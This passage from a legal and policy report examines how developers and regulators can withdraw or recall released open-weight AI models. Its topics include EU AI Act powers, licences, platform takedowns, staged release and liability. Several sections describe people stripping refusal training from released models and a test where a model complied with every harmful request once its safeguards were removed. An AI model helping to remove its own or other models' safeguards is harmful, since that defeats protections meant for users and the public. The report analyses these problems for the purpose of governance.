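Borrowing the definitions would also leave gaps. A recall applies to systems that deployers have, and the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. A recall of M would therefore cover a hospital but not a patient running M at home. Supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only in the course of a commercial activity, so a withdrawal might not cover a volunteer who reposts M for free.

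### When the Commission can act

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The only condition stated for the third power is that its use be "necessary and appropriate". But a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes recall as a way of enforcing the Act's obligations, so M's developer could argue that the Commission must first identify a breach or a systemic risk.

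The dosing fault may be neither. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could also recommend a lethal dose. The Commission would have a better case against a model that gave expert help in attacking hospital computers.

When the Commission can act also depends on the model's release date. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025, which include Llama 3.1. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, so the Commission can already act on it.

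### From request to fine

The Commission's detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A case could go through these steps:

1. The Commission demands documents, or access to the model for an evaluation. Access can include the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. With M, the Commission could download the weights itself but would still need the developer's test records.
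2. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the model poses systemic risk and the developer offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter there.
3. It requests a measure, such as withdrawal.
4. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can open proceedings and send its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the evidence.
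5. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the failure must be intentional or negligent. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Interim measures suit open weights better than a recall because the Commission can act before many people have copies.

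Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it against a hosting site that merely stores M or a hobbyist who has a copy.

| Request | What M's developer can do | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Limit new downloads to approved users, or change the licence for them | Unaffected; under an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0, earlier users keep their rights |
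| Withdraw | Close its page, and ask hosting sites and commercial suppliers to stop | Still usable, though fewer firms may pass them on |
| Recall | Ask deployers to delete, disable or replace the file | Each deployer decides |

The "return" of a model would achieve nothing, since someone who sends a file back still has it.

The developer also needs a precise request, because the Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove "ineffective". A developer that closed its download page and wrote to every firm it knew of could face a second investigation because strangers kept copying the file. A request that listed specific steps would be safer for the developer than one requiring M to disappear from the European market.

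#### When a failure to recall ends

The Commission has five years to fine a provider for an infringement. For "continuing or repeated conduct", the five years start when the conduct ends, so the regulation applies a version of the continuing-violation doctrine to fines.

M's developer stopped supplying the faulty file on 1 October 2027. If supplying it broke the Act, the Commission would have five years, until about 1 October 2032, to impose a fine. Requests for information and other investigative steps restart this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

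It is harder to tell when a failure to recall ends. Suppose the Commission requested a recall in January 2028, and the developer did nothing until January 2030, when it wrote to every deployer it could find. If the request required reasonable efforts, the failure ended in January 2030 and the five-year time limit began then. If it required the removal of every copy, the failure might never end, and the Commission could impose a fine decades later. The first reading is preferable because the second could leave the developer with no protection from the time limit.

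### The amendments of July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, mainly by giving businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. It also left Article 93, the fines for model providers, and the definitions of withdrawal and recall unchanged.

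It did strengthen the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can order such a system withdrawn or recalled. If M's developer sold its own chatbot built on M, the office could act against the chatbot. National authorities would generally deal with a health app that another company built on M.

The office can also impose daily penalties on the makers of these systems, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, until they comply. For models, Article 101 mentions periodic payments in its rules for setting the amount, but it expressly grants only the power to impose fines. If a developer could not retrieve every copy of M, a daily penalty for that failure would have no end date, whereas a fine is a single sum that must be proportionate.

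### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories that find a model's risk unacceptable, or expect it to become so soon, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The chapter does not explain how to recall weights.

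It puts more weight on decisions before release. Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, including against people who try to remove them by fine-tuning. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case safeguards fail. One suggested precaution is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". M's developer could have offered the model through an API for six months and studied the problems users reported before publishing the weights. That might have caught M's dosing fault, which the developer discovered six months after release.

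Özcan and colleagues read the Code as relying on safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor open models afterwards. That is broadly right, but several duties do continue:

- Signatories must monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting users' feedback and searching software repositories and public forums, which a developer can do without any logs.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within 10 days of learning that the model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health.
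- They must update their risk report if new evidence undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe.

The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. If the Code covered M and the developer learned of Ana's overdose in July 2028, the developer would have to report her case within 15 days, even though it had closed its page nine months earlier. It would not have to find the copy that hurt her.

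The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and all three have released open weights. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance another way. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since a recital to the 2026 amendments describes the codes as having "limited legal effect".

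### California and New York

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but it did not become law. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down other people's copies. The final text limited the shutdown duty to training, and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, but a copy on someone else's computer was outside the developer's control. A company could therefore have ended most of its duty by publishing the weights.

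The bill would have addressed that problem earlier, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure and does not impose a shutdown duty. It took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify it, so the requirement covers releasing weights. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

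Senate Bill 53 requires developers, even after release, to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But this duty does not require them to correct or withdraw the model. A company that promised in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise.

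New York's legislation changed in a similar way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

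Neither state's law would do much about M, because both concentrate on catastrophes. California's threshold is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and Ana's overdose falls far below it.

### Bans on possession and supply

A legislature can also put the duty on the people who have copies. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it at the end of that year.

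The bill's definition covers programs and "any information in electronic form", so it would include model weights even if they are only data. But it is limited to items "made or adapted" for producing such images. A derivative fine-tuned for that purpose would qualify, while the general image model it came from would not, even if a user could misuse it.

That limit makes a ban on possession workable. A derivative built to produce abuse images has no legitimate use for the general public, so it is fair to prosecute someone who keeps one. M has thousands of ordinary users, most of whom have never asked it about drugs. A law against possessing M would criminalize users who had not heard of the fault, as well as researchers who study it.

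EU law on the same subject mainly targets supply and use. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned placing AI systems on the market if they are intended to generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, if they lack reasonable safeguards. Deployers must not use a system to generate such material.

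Under a recital to the 2026 amendments that addresses the ban, a provider must respond when people get around its safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including through "open-source releases". The provider of a hosted image generator could block the offending requests, while the provider of a downloadable one could publish a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove derivatives made for abuse. The recital does not excuse an open release that lacked reasonable safeguards from the start.

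### Orders that nobody can obey

American judges enforce injunctions through civil contempt, fining or jailing a defendant until it obeys. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court stated that there is no reason to continue a contempt case if the defendant cannot obey. The tax authorities had sought company records from Richard Rylander, the president of two corporations, and a court ordered him to produce them. He swore that he did not have them but refused to answer questions about it. The Court held that he had to provide evidence that he could not comply, and that it was too late to dispute the original order.

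M's developer should therefore raise the problem before a judge issues an order. Evidence would be easy to find, since any engineer could testify that the company has no connection to downloaded files. The developer would also have to show that it had done what it could. Federal appeals courts generally do not hold a party in contempt if it has taken all reasonable steps to comply.

#### Inability of the developer's own making

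A regulator could answer that the developer itself made compliance impossible. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), a man put about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing an arbitration worth some $20 million, then claimed that he could not get the money back for his creditors. A federal appeals court upheld his jailing for contempt and held that he could not rely on an impossibility he had created.

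The comparison with Lawrence is much weaker for M's developer. Lawrence was hiding money from a foreseeable claim, and the court believed he could still recover it. M's developer published for commercial reasons before it knew of the fault, and no amount of pressure would give it access to other people's computers. The comparison would be fair if a developer learned that an order was coming and rushed to publish the weights first.

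#### Difficulty and impossibility in Europe

European courts also distinguish between impossibility and difficulty. In *Commission v Belgium* (1986), Belgium had failed to recover unlawful state aid from a maker of bathroom ceramics, and cited the company's poor finances in its defence. The Court of Justice held that only absolute impossibility was a defence, and that Belgium could have had the company wound up. A government that met unforeseen difficulties had to tell the Commission and propose alternatives.

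That rule concerns governments, but a court could reasonably expect the same of a company. In that case, M's developer could not refuse a whole request just because part of it was impossible. It should explain which copies it cannot reach, offer to contact the deployers it knows of, and carry out the rest of the request.

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that must erase personal data it has published must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others processing the data that the person wants copies deleted. A recall request for weights could follow the same pattern, with a list of deployers and hosting sites to contact and a date for reporting back.

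Article 101 also protects developers by allowing fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A developer that promptly did everything it could to recall its model has not negligently failed to recall it. The Commission could still fine it for an earlier breach, such as releasing a model with systemic risk without properly assessing that risk. The developer could have avoided that breach, so being unable to recall the model later would be no defence.

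## What withdrawing weights can achieve in practice

A regulator or court can expect M's developer to do only what is possible. Once strangers have the weights, the developer can take six steps, and deleting the official download is the only one it can take without anyone else's help.

| Step | Who must cooperate | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the official download | Nobody | New downloads from that page | Every existing copy |
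| Ask platforms to remove copies and derivatives | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Public copies that the platform can identify | Private copies, unlabelled derivatives, sites that refuse |
| End the licence | Users, or a court that can order them to stop | Known users, if the licence allows it | Anonymous users, and everyone under an irrevocable licence |
| Warn deployers | Each firm that runs M in a product | All of that firm's customers | Firms the developer has never heard of |
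| Ask cloud hosts to stop serving M | Each host | All of that host's customers | Customers who change hosts or run the file themselves |
| Publish a replacement | Each user | People who switch | The old file, which still works |

### Deleting the official page

Microsoft has taken down released models at least three times since 2024, and copies survived each time.

In mid-April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The team apologised on Hugging Face for missing a required toxicity test, which checks for abusive or hateful output, and promised to release the model again after finishing the test. By then, several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

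Popular models spread quickly. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on 15 notable releases in June and July 2026, counts 4.3 million downloads in 30 days from the original pages alone, an average of almost 290,000 per model, though one automated system can account for many downloads. M's page was open for seven months.

Deleting weights is even less effective when they have been public for a long time. At the end of August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model that was nearly two years old, and gave no public reason. Volunteers uploaded a copy under another account. The deletion mainly affected people whose software downloaded the model from Runway's address and failed until they switched it to a copy.

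Microsoft withdrew only part of VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September after finding people using it in unintended ways, according to the notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). A community backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), preserves an earlier version of the notice, in which Microsoft said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer of open weights could meet that condition, and Microsoft later dropped it.

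Microsoft's official page for the smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, stayed on Hugging Face. The larger version remains available through copies uploaded by other people. One of these, Vladiussion's *VibeVoice*, lists an earlier re-upload as its source and had three downloads in the latest month on record. That count is a poor measure of how many people use the larger version, because there are other copies and people who already have the file don't need to download it again.

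The latest case is Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image model with 4 billion weights. Microsoft released it under the MIT licence in July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), and removed it from Hugging Face around the end of that month. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* gives no reason for the removal but offers an unmodified copy, with checksums that let users confirm the file has not changed since M-vdBerg saved it. ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow*, a documentation page for the popular image-generation program, sends users to a repackaged copy. Newcomers who follow it may never learn that Microsoft withdrew the original.

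Withdrawing a hosted model is much more effective than withdrawing released weights, because users have no copy of the model to keep running. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 at the US government's request, shortly after their launch.

Google's handling of its Gemma models falls between the two. Gemma is open-weight, but Google also let people try it on AI Studio, a website for developers. Around the start of November 2025, Google removed it from that site after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google explained that non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions. It kept the model available through its API, and the weights stayed online for anyone to download.

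The removal was a sensible response to that complaint, because it affected the people most likely to mistake Gemma's answers for facts. But any downloaded copy could still produce the false statement.

### Asking platforms to remove copies

American copyright law protects platforms from liability for what their users upload if they follow the notice-and-takedown procedure, which gives them a strong reason to remove files when a rights holder complains. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, point out that this procedure covers only copyright, and that no clear legal standard exists for harmful AI models. A developer that chose a permissive licence would have no copyright complaint anyway, because it gave everyone permission to redistribute the file.

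The developer can still ask people who host copies to remove or label them. M-vdBerg promises to take the Mage-Flow copy down if a rights holder objects, although the MIT licence does not require it. Some people who repost models only want to preserve them for research, and would probably agree to such a request if the model produces lethal advice.

If the uploader refuses to withdraw the weights, the outcome depends on the platform's own rules. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a modified model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, as did several models that other people marketed similarly, and the company did not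 respond to questions about the difference. M would be a harder case because nobody designed it to cause harm. Hugging Face would have to either remove a general-purpose model over one fault or attach a warning to it, and the warning seems more proportionate.

#### How many copies there are to find

The best count of copies covers models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 each. The number varies widely, and other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or about nine each. Deleting an original therefore leaves its copies on other accounts, often in formats that are easier to run on a home computer.

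In the same data, three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies 10a Labs had counted there. A developer that persuaded a few prolific accounts to delete their uploads could therefore remove a large share of the public copies of its model. Copies of M might be easier to remove than copies of the models in this study, because people seek out those models for the feature that makes them dangerous and have no such reason to want a model that gives wrong doses.

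Derivatives are harder to find than copies. A search for M's name would miss Ben's derivative if the firm had renamed it without naming M as the parent.

#### Moving from one platform to another

When one platform removes model files, users can move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that reproduce the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users had been making pornography with such models without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

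A developer withdrawing a model that people want to misuse should therefore contact all the main platforms at once, before announcing anything. For M, early publicity does more good than harm, because many users need to hear about the fault and few people would rush to save a copy of a model because it gets doses wrong.

### Ending the licence

Developers who publish weights under common open-source licences cannot take the permission back. The Apache 2.0 licence is expressly irrevocable, except that its patent rights end if the user brings certain patent suits. Microsoft therefore could not retract the Apache licence on WizardLM-2, as Gagnon and colleagues observe. The MIT licence does not mention revocation, and it permits almost any use. Microsoft released VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, although the company described both as intended for research only.

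Companies keep more control when they write licences for their own models. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. This would not help M's developer much, because a hospital that follows M's bad advice has not breached the licence by doing so. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. It also reserved the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the weights file gave the licensor no technical means to do this.

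#### A revocable open-source licence

Gagnon and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers releasing a model reserve the power to add restrictions on use, require everyone to move to a newer version, or revoke the licence. They offer draft clauses to add to the Apache and MIT licences, and suggest calling the results "Modifiable" licences so that users know what they are accepting.

Under the proposal, the developer could use these powers only in good faith, on grounds it can reasonably demonstrate, to fix the model's shortcomings, prevent its own liability or prevent harm to society. It would have to treat all users alike, and could not revoke a competitor's licence or withdraw a free model to start charging for it. Users would get time to adapt, and how much would depend on the danger and the difficulty of switching. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice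 too.

The paper gives the example of a model that analyses body movement to prevent workplace accidents. If the developer learned that people were using the model for mass surveillance, the developer could ban that use for everyone and allow 30 days to comply. Under a similar licence, M's developer could have required all users to replace M by 31 October 2027.

Many open-source advocates would object. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, does not consider a program free if its developer can revoke the licence of someone who has done nothing wrong. Businesses might also avoid a model that they could lose at short notice. Gagnon and colleagues reply that companies increasingly build products that can switch between models, though they concede that switching is expensive. They add that some developers would release more if they could later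 change their minds.

#### People who can be found

Revoking a licence does not delete existing copies of the weights. Gagnon and colleagues accept that distribution through GitHub and Hugging Face has no "kill switch". They suggest that users could register for a newsletter about licence changes, but acknowledge that the open-source community might resent this and that the developer would have to look after the addresses. Notices can also fail to reach users when an intermediary has abandoned a project.

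To enforce a revocation against someone who ignores it, the developer has to identify that person, show that the model is still in use, and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. Someone running M offline leaves the developer no trace to find. A criminal in another country has no reason to care about the licence.

The developer would also need a legal right to enforce. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a computer calculates them. If it does not, the licence can work only as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who got M from a friend and never saw the terms might have no obligation to the developer.

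Revocation would thus reach roughly the same people as a warning, but would give them a stronger reason to act. A health app's maker that knew of the fault might ignore a warning and hope nobody got hurt, but if it ignored a revocation, M's developer could sue it immediately.

The new power could also count against the developer. If the developer had reserved the right to stop people using M and did nothing after learning of the lethal doses, a jury might think it more careless than a developer that never had the right. A court applying the EU directive might also treat the power to require updates as further evidence that the developer kept control of M. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise against such licences, even though they would make withdrawal easier.

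### Deployers and cloud hosts

Cloud hosts, which run other developers' models on their own machines and charge for access, can protect all their customers at once. A firm that runs M in its own product can do the same.

But a host may have no reason to stop serving a model when its developer asks. OctoAI, a cloud company, had begun serving WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that OctoAI kept the model available as an experiment and ran its own toxicity test. The Apache licence allowed this, and the test was a reasonable answer to Microsoft's stated reason for the withdrawal. A host could not deal with M's fault so easily, because it would have to check doses for hundreds of drugs.

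OctoAI had listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the older model that Microsoft had started from. A customer who read that WizardLM-2 had been withdrawn might not have realised they were using it. Hosts should publish the exact origin of every model they serve, so that customers can tell when a developer's warning applies to them.

A developer can use its licence to gain more control over companies that host its model. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies that earn more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to Kimi K3 as a service. A developer could use such an agreement to require the host to stop serving the model within a day of receiving a safety notice. This would be easier to enforce against a large host than an anonymous downloader, because the host has an address, assets and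 a signed contract.

Withdrawing weights would work best for very large models. Kimi K3 takes up 1.5 terabytes, so most people will probably use it through a host. But its licence does not treat customer-facing chatbots or features built into other products as selling the model as a service. If M had the same terms, a firm running its own copy inside a health app would not need an agreement.

For small models, a request to a different kind of platform may be more useful. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool and library for running models on one's own computer, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. If M's users behaved similarly, asking Ollama to replace the default file would protect more new users than asking Hugging Face to remove an old one. People who had already installed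 M would still have to update it.

### Publishing a replacement

Of these steps, only a replacement gives users something in return for giving up the old file, but uptake is often poor, as Log4j showed. Uptake also depends heavily on why the weights were withdrawn. People who ask M about medicines want correct doses, so the corrected version serves them better. Someone who used VibeVoice to imitate a real person's voice would have no reason to accept a version that prevented it.

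Where the developer puts the replacement also affects who receives it. Much software fetches a model from a fixed address, which is why Runway's deletion broke programs. If M's developer had put the corrected files at the old address, programs that downloaded M from there would have received the correction automatically, unless they were set to fetch a particular version. Copies saved elsewhere would not have changed.

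When the old version can kill people, replacing its files in place is less risky than leaving them up, but the change can still cause problems for careful users. A hospital that has tested M for one purpose does not want a different model to arrive overnight under the same name. The developer can reduce this problem by announcing the change prominently, numbering the versions, and describing what it changed and tested.

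### Precautions that must come before release

No step taken after release reaches every copy of the weights, so developers have to take some precautions beforehand. Courts will usually judge a developer's care by what it did before release.

#### Staged access

Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service before publishing the weights, a precaution that the EU's Code of Practice also suggests. A developer that finds a serious fault during the hosted stage can still cancel the release. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, made it available immediately through its apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November, so the hosted stage could last at most 12 days.

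Twelve days is enough to notice a fault that appears in ordinary conversation, but probably not a rare one. M's developer needed six months to learn about the dosing errors. Instead of waiting a fixed period, a developer could publish the weights only after meeting set conditions, such as reviewing a minimum number of medical conversations without finding a serious error.

Staged access also gives outsiders time to test. Before Moonshot published the weights of its previous model, Kimi K3, government agencies measured how well the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32%, against 24% for a rival open model, GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most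 capable models in the comparison did so on an average of 20. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Outside testing informed the public but did not prevent the release, because nobody had the power to stop it based on the results. Özcan and colleagues propose widening access to a model only as evidence shows that doing so is safe. The main obstacle they identify is that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model as dangerous as one that another company has held back.

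#### Testing for misuse

A developer can also test what a model could do for someone who adapts it for harm. OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that, on problems requiring practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Other leading open models performed about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could make new biological capabilities publicly available.

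Comparing a model with its rivals is useful but easy to abuse. If similar models are already public, withholding one more prevents little harm. But every developer can make this argument, and the general level of danger will rise with each release that is only slightly more dangerous than the last. A developer using this argument in court would also need to show that the earlier models were as dangerous, not merely that they scored well on the same test.

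Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. M might have passed every test its developer ran and still recommended a lethal dose of a drug the tests did not cover.

#### Removing dangerous material from training

A model that never learned something dangerous cannot reveal it when its safeguards fail. Moonshot used this approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

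| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and the removal cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot trained both versions and published the difference, so outsiders can judge how much the precaution achieved.

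The effect was probably modest in part because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. Moonshot could keep attack material out of the new training, but the model already had whatever K3 had learned. Hacking skill also overlaps heavily with programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A developer that wanted a larger reduction would probably have to exclude attack material earlier in training or accept a model that is worse at programming.

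Filtering training data can work better than adding safeguards later for knowledge that most users never need. In 2025 a team including Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper filtered out text about biological threats, then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the filtered material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added at the end of training, without losing other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in a question, so filtering does less to stop someone who already has the right documents.

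This method would not have fixed M's fault. A developer can leave out instructions for making a weapon, but a model that answers health questions has to learn about medicines. M needed better medical data and more thorough testing of the doses it gives.

#### Safeguards that survive further training

Removing a released model's training to refuse dangerous requests has become common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular approach, up from about 600 in 2024. By 11 November 2026, a week after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Stokel-Walker found someone advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker also cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request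 after researchers removed its safeguards.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that last, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an unsolved problem. A developer can show that a new safeguard withstood the attacks it was tested against. Attackers can later try others for as long as they like, and a released file keeps only the protection it had on the day of its release.

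A developer should therefore assume that someone will remove the refusals, and decide whether the model would be safe to publish without them. If it would not be, adding refusals is a weak reason to publish it. Refusals can still protect users who don't want to remove them, such as a person in distress who asks a chatbot about overdoses.

#### Locks and expiry dates

A developer could also make the weights run only on approved hardware. It would encrypt the file and arrange for particular chips to decrypt it internally, so that the computer's owner could use the model without seeing the weights. The developer could then refuse to renew the decryption key if it found a fault. This would be much closer to a real recall, because a copy on any other machine would be useless. The protection would end if anyone extracted the decrypted weights.

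A developer can easily add an expiry date to the program that runs a model, but not to the weights, which are a list of numbers. The program can check the date and stop the model from running, but anyone with readable weights can use a different program. An expiry date therefore works only if encryption or some other method keeps the weights from the user.

Locks also take away most of what people want from open weights, because users could not freely inspect, retrain or share the model and would depend on the developer's continued approval. Locks could still suit hospitals that need to keep patients' data on their own machines but do not need to modify the model. If M's developer had supplied them with locked copies, it could have disabled those copies on 1 September 2027, provided it had first given the hospitals a safe replacement.

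## Who pays when others modify or misuse the weights

Precautions before release lower the risk of harm but do not remove it. When a copy of a released model hurts someone, the victim may be able to sue the developer, a firm that retrained the model, the company that put it into a product, or a criminal who deliberately used it to cause harm. The criminal is usually the most to blame but also the hardest to find. Victims therefore have good reason to sue the developer, which is often the richest and easiest to find, even when somebody else behaved worse.

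### When a later act ends the developer's liability

#### Crime

American courts generally ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. If it was, a stranger's crime does not necessarily end the defendant's liability. Ramakrishnan cites a Restatement rule to this effect and *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax, and his widow alleged that the spores came from a US Army laboratory. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such dangerous material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

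Courts treat ordinary goods differently. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check whether customers have a driving licence, even though some unlicensed drivers will foreseeably hurt people.

A general-purpose model is usually more like the car. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches a beginner to program well enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely because it released the model. A model that could attack a hospital's network with little human help would be closer to the anthrax. If the developer's own tests had revealed that ability, the developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, though it could still argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead.

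Some people in the industry want a much simpler rule. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng argues that only applications built for particular needs should create liability, not the models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open how far their liability should extend.

#### Removed safeguards

A New York case about factory machinery shows how courts might treat the removal of a model's refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a customer had cut a hole in the safety gate of its plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was hurt reaching through the hole. The state's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a customer's substantial alteration.

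The same court qualified that rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone removed the guard. Hobart, the maker, knew that buyers removed these guards. The court held that a maker may have a duty to warn about using a machine without its guard, even when the guard's removal defeats a design claim. A federal jury had already assigned 95% of the companies' blame to the shop and 5% to Hobart, and a federal appeals court upheld that verdict in 1999.

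AI developers also know that people remove safeguards. A warning would not help the person who removes them, but it could help someone who comes across the altered copy without knowing its history, such as a parent choosing a chatbot for a child. A manufacturer like Hobart can often design a guard that is hard to remove, but no AI developer yet knows how to make refusals permanent. That weakens a claim that the developer should have built better refusals, and strengthens a claim that it should not have published a model that was safe only because of them.

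#### Modification

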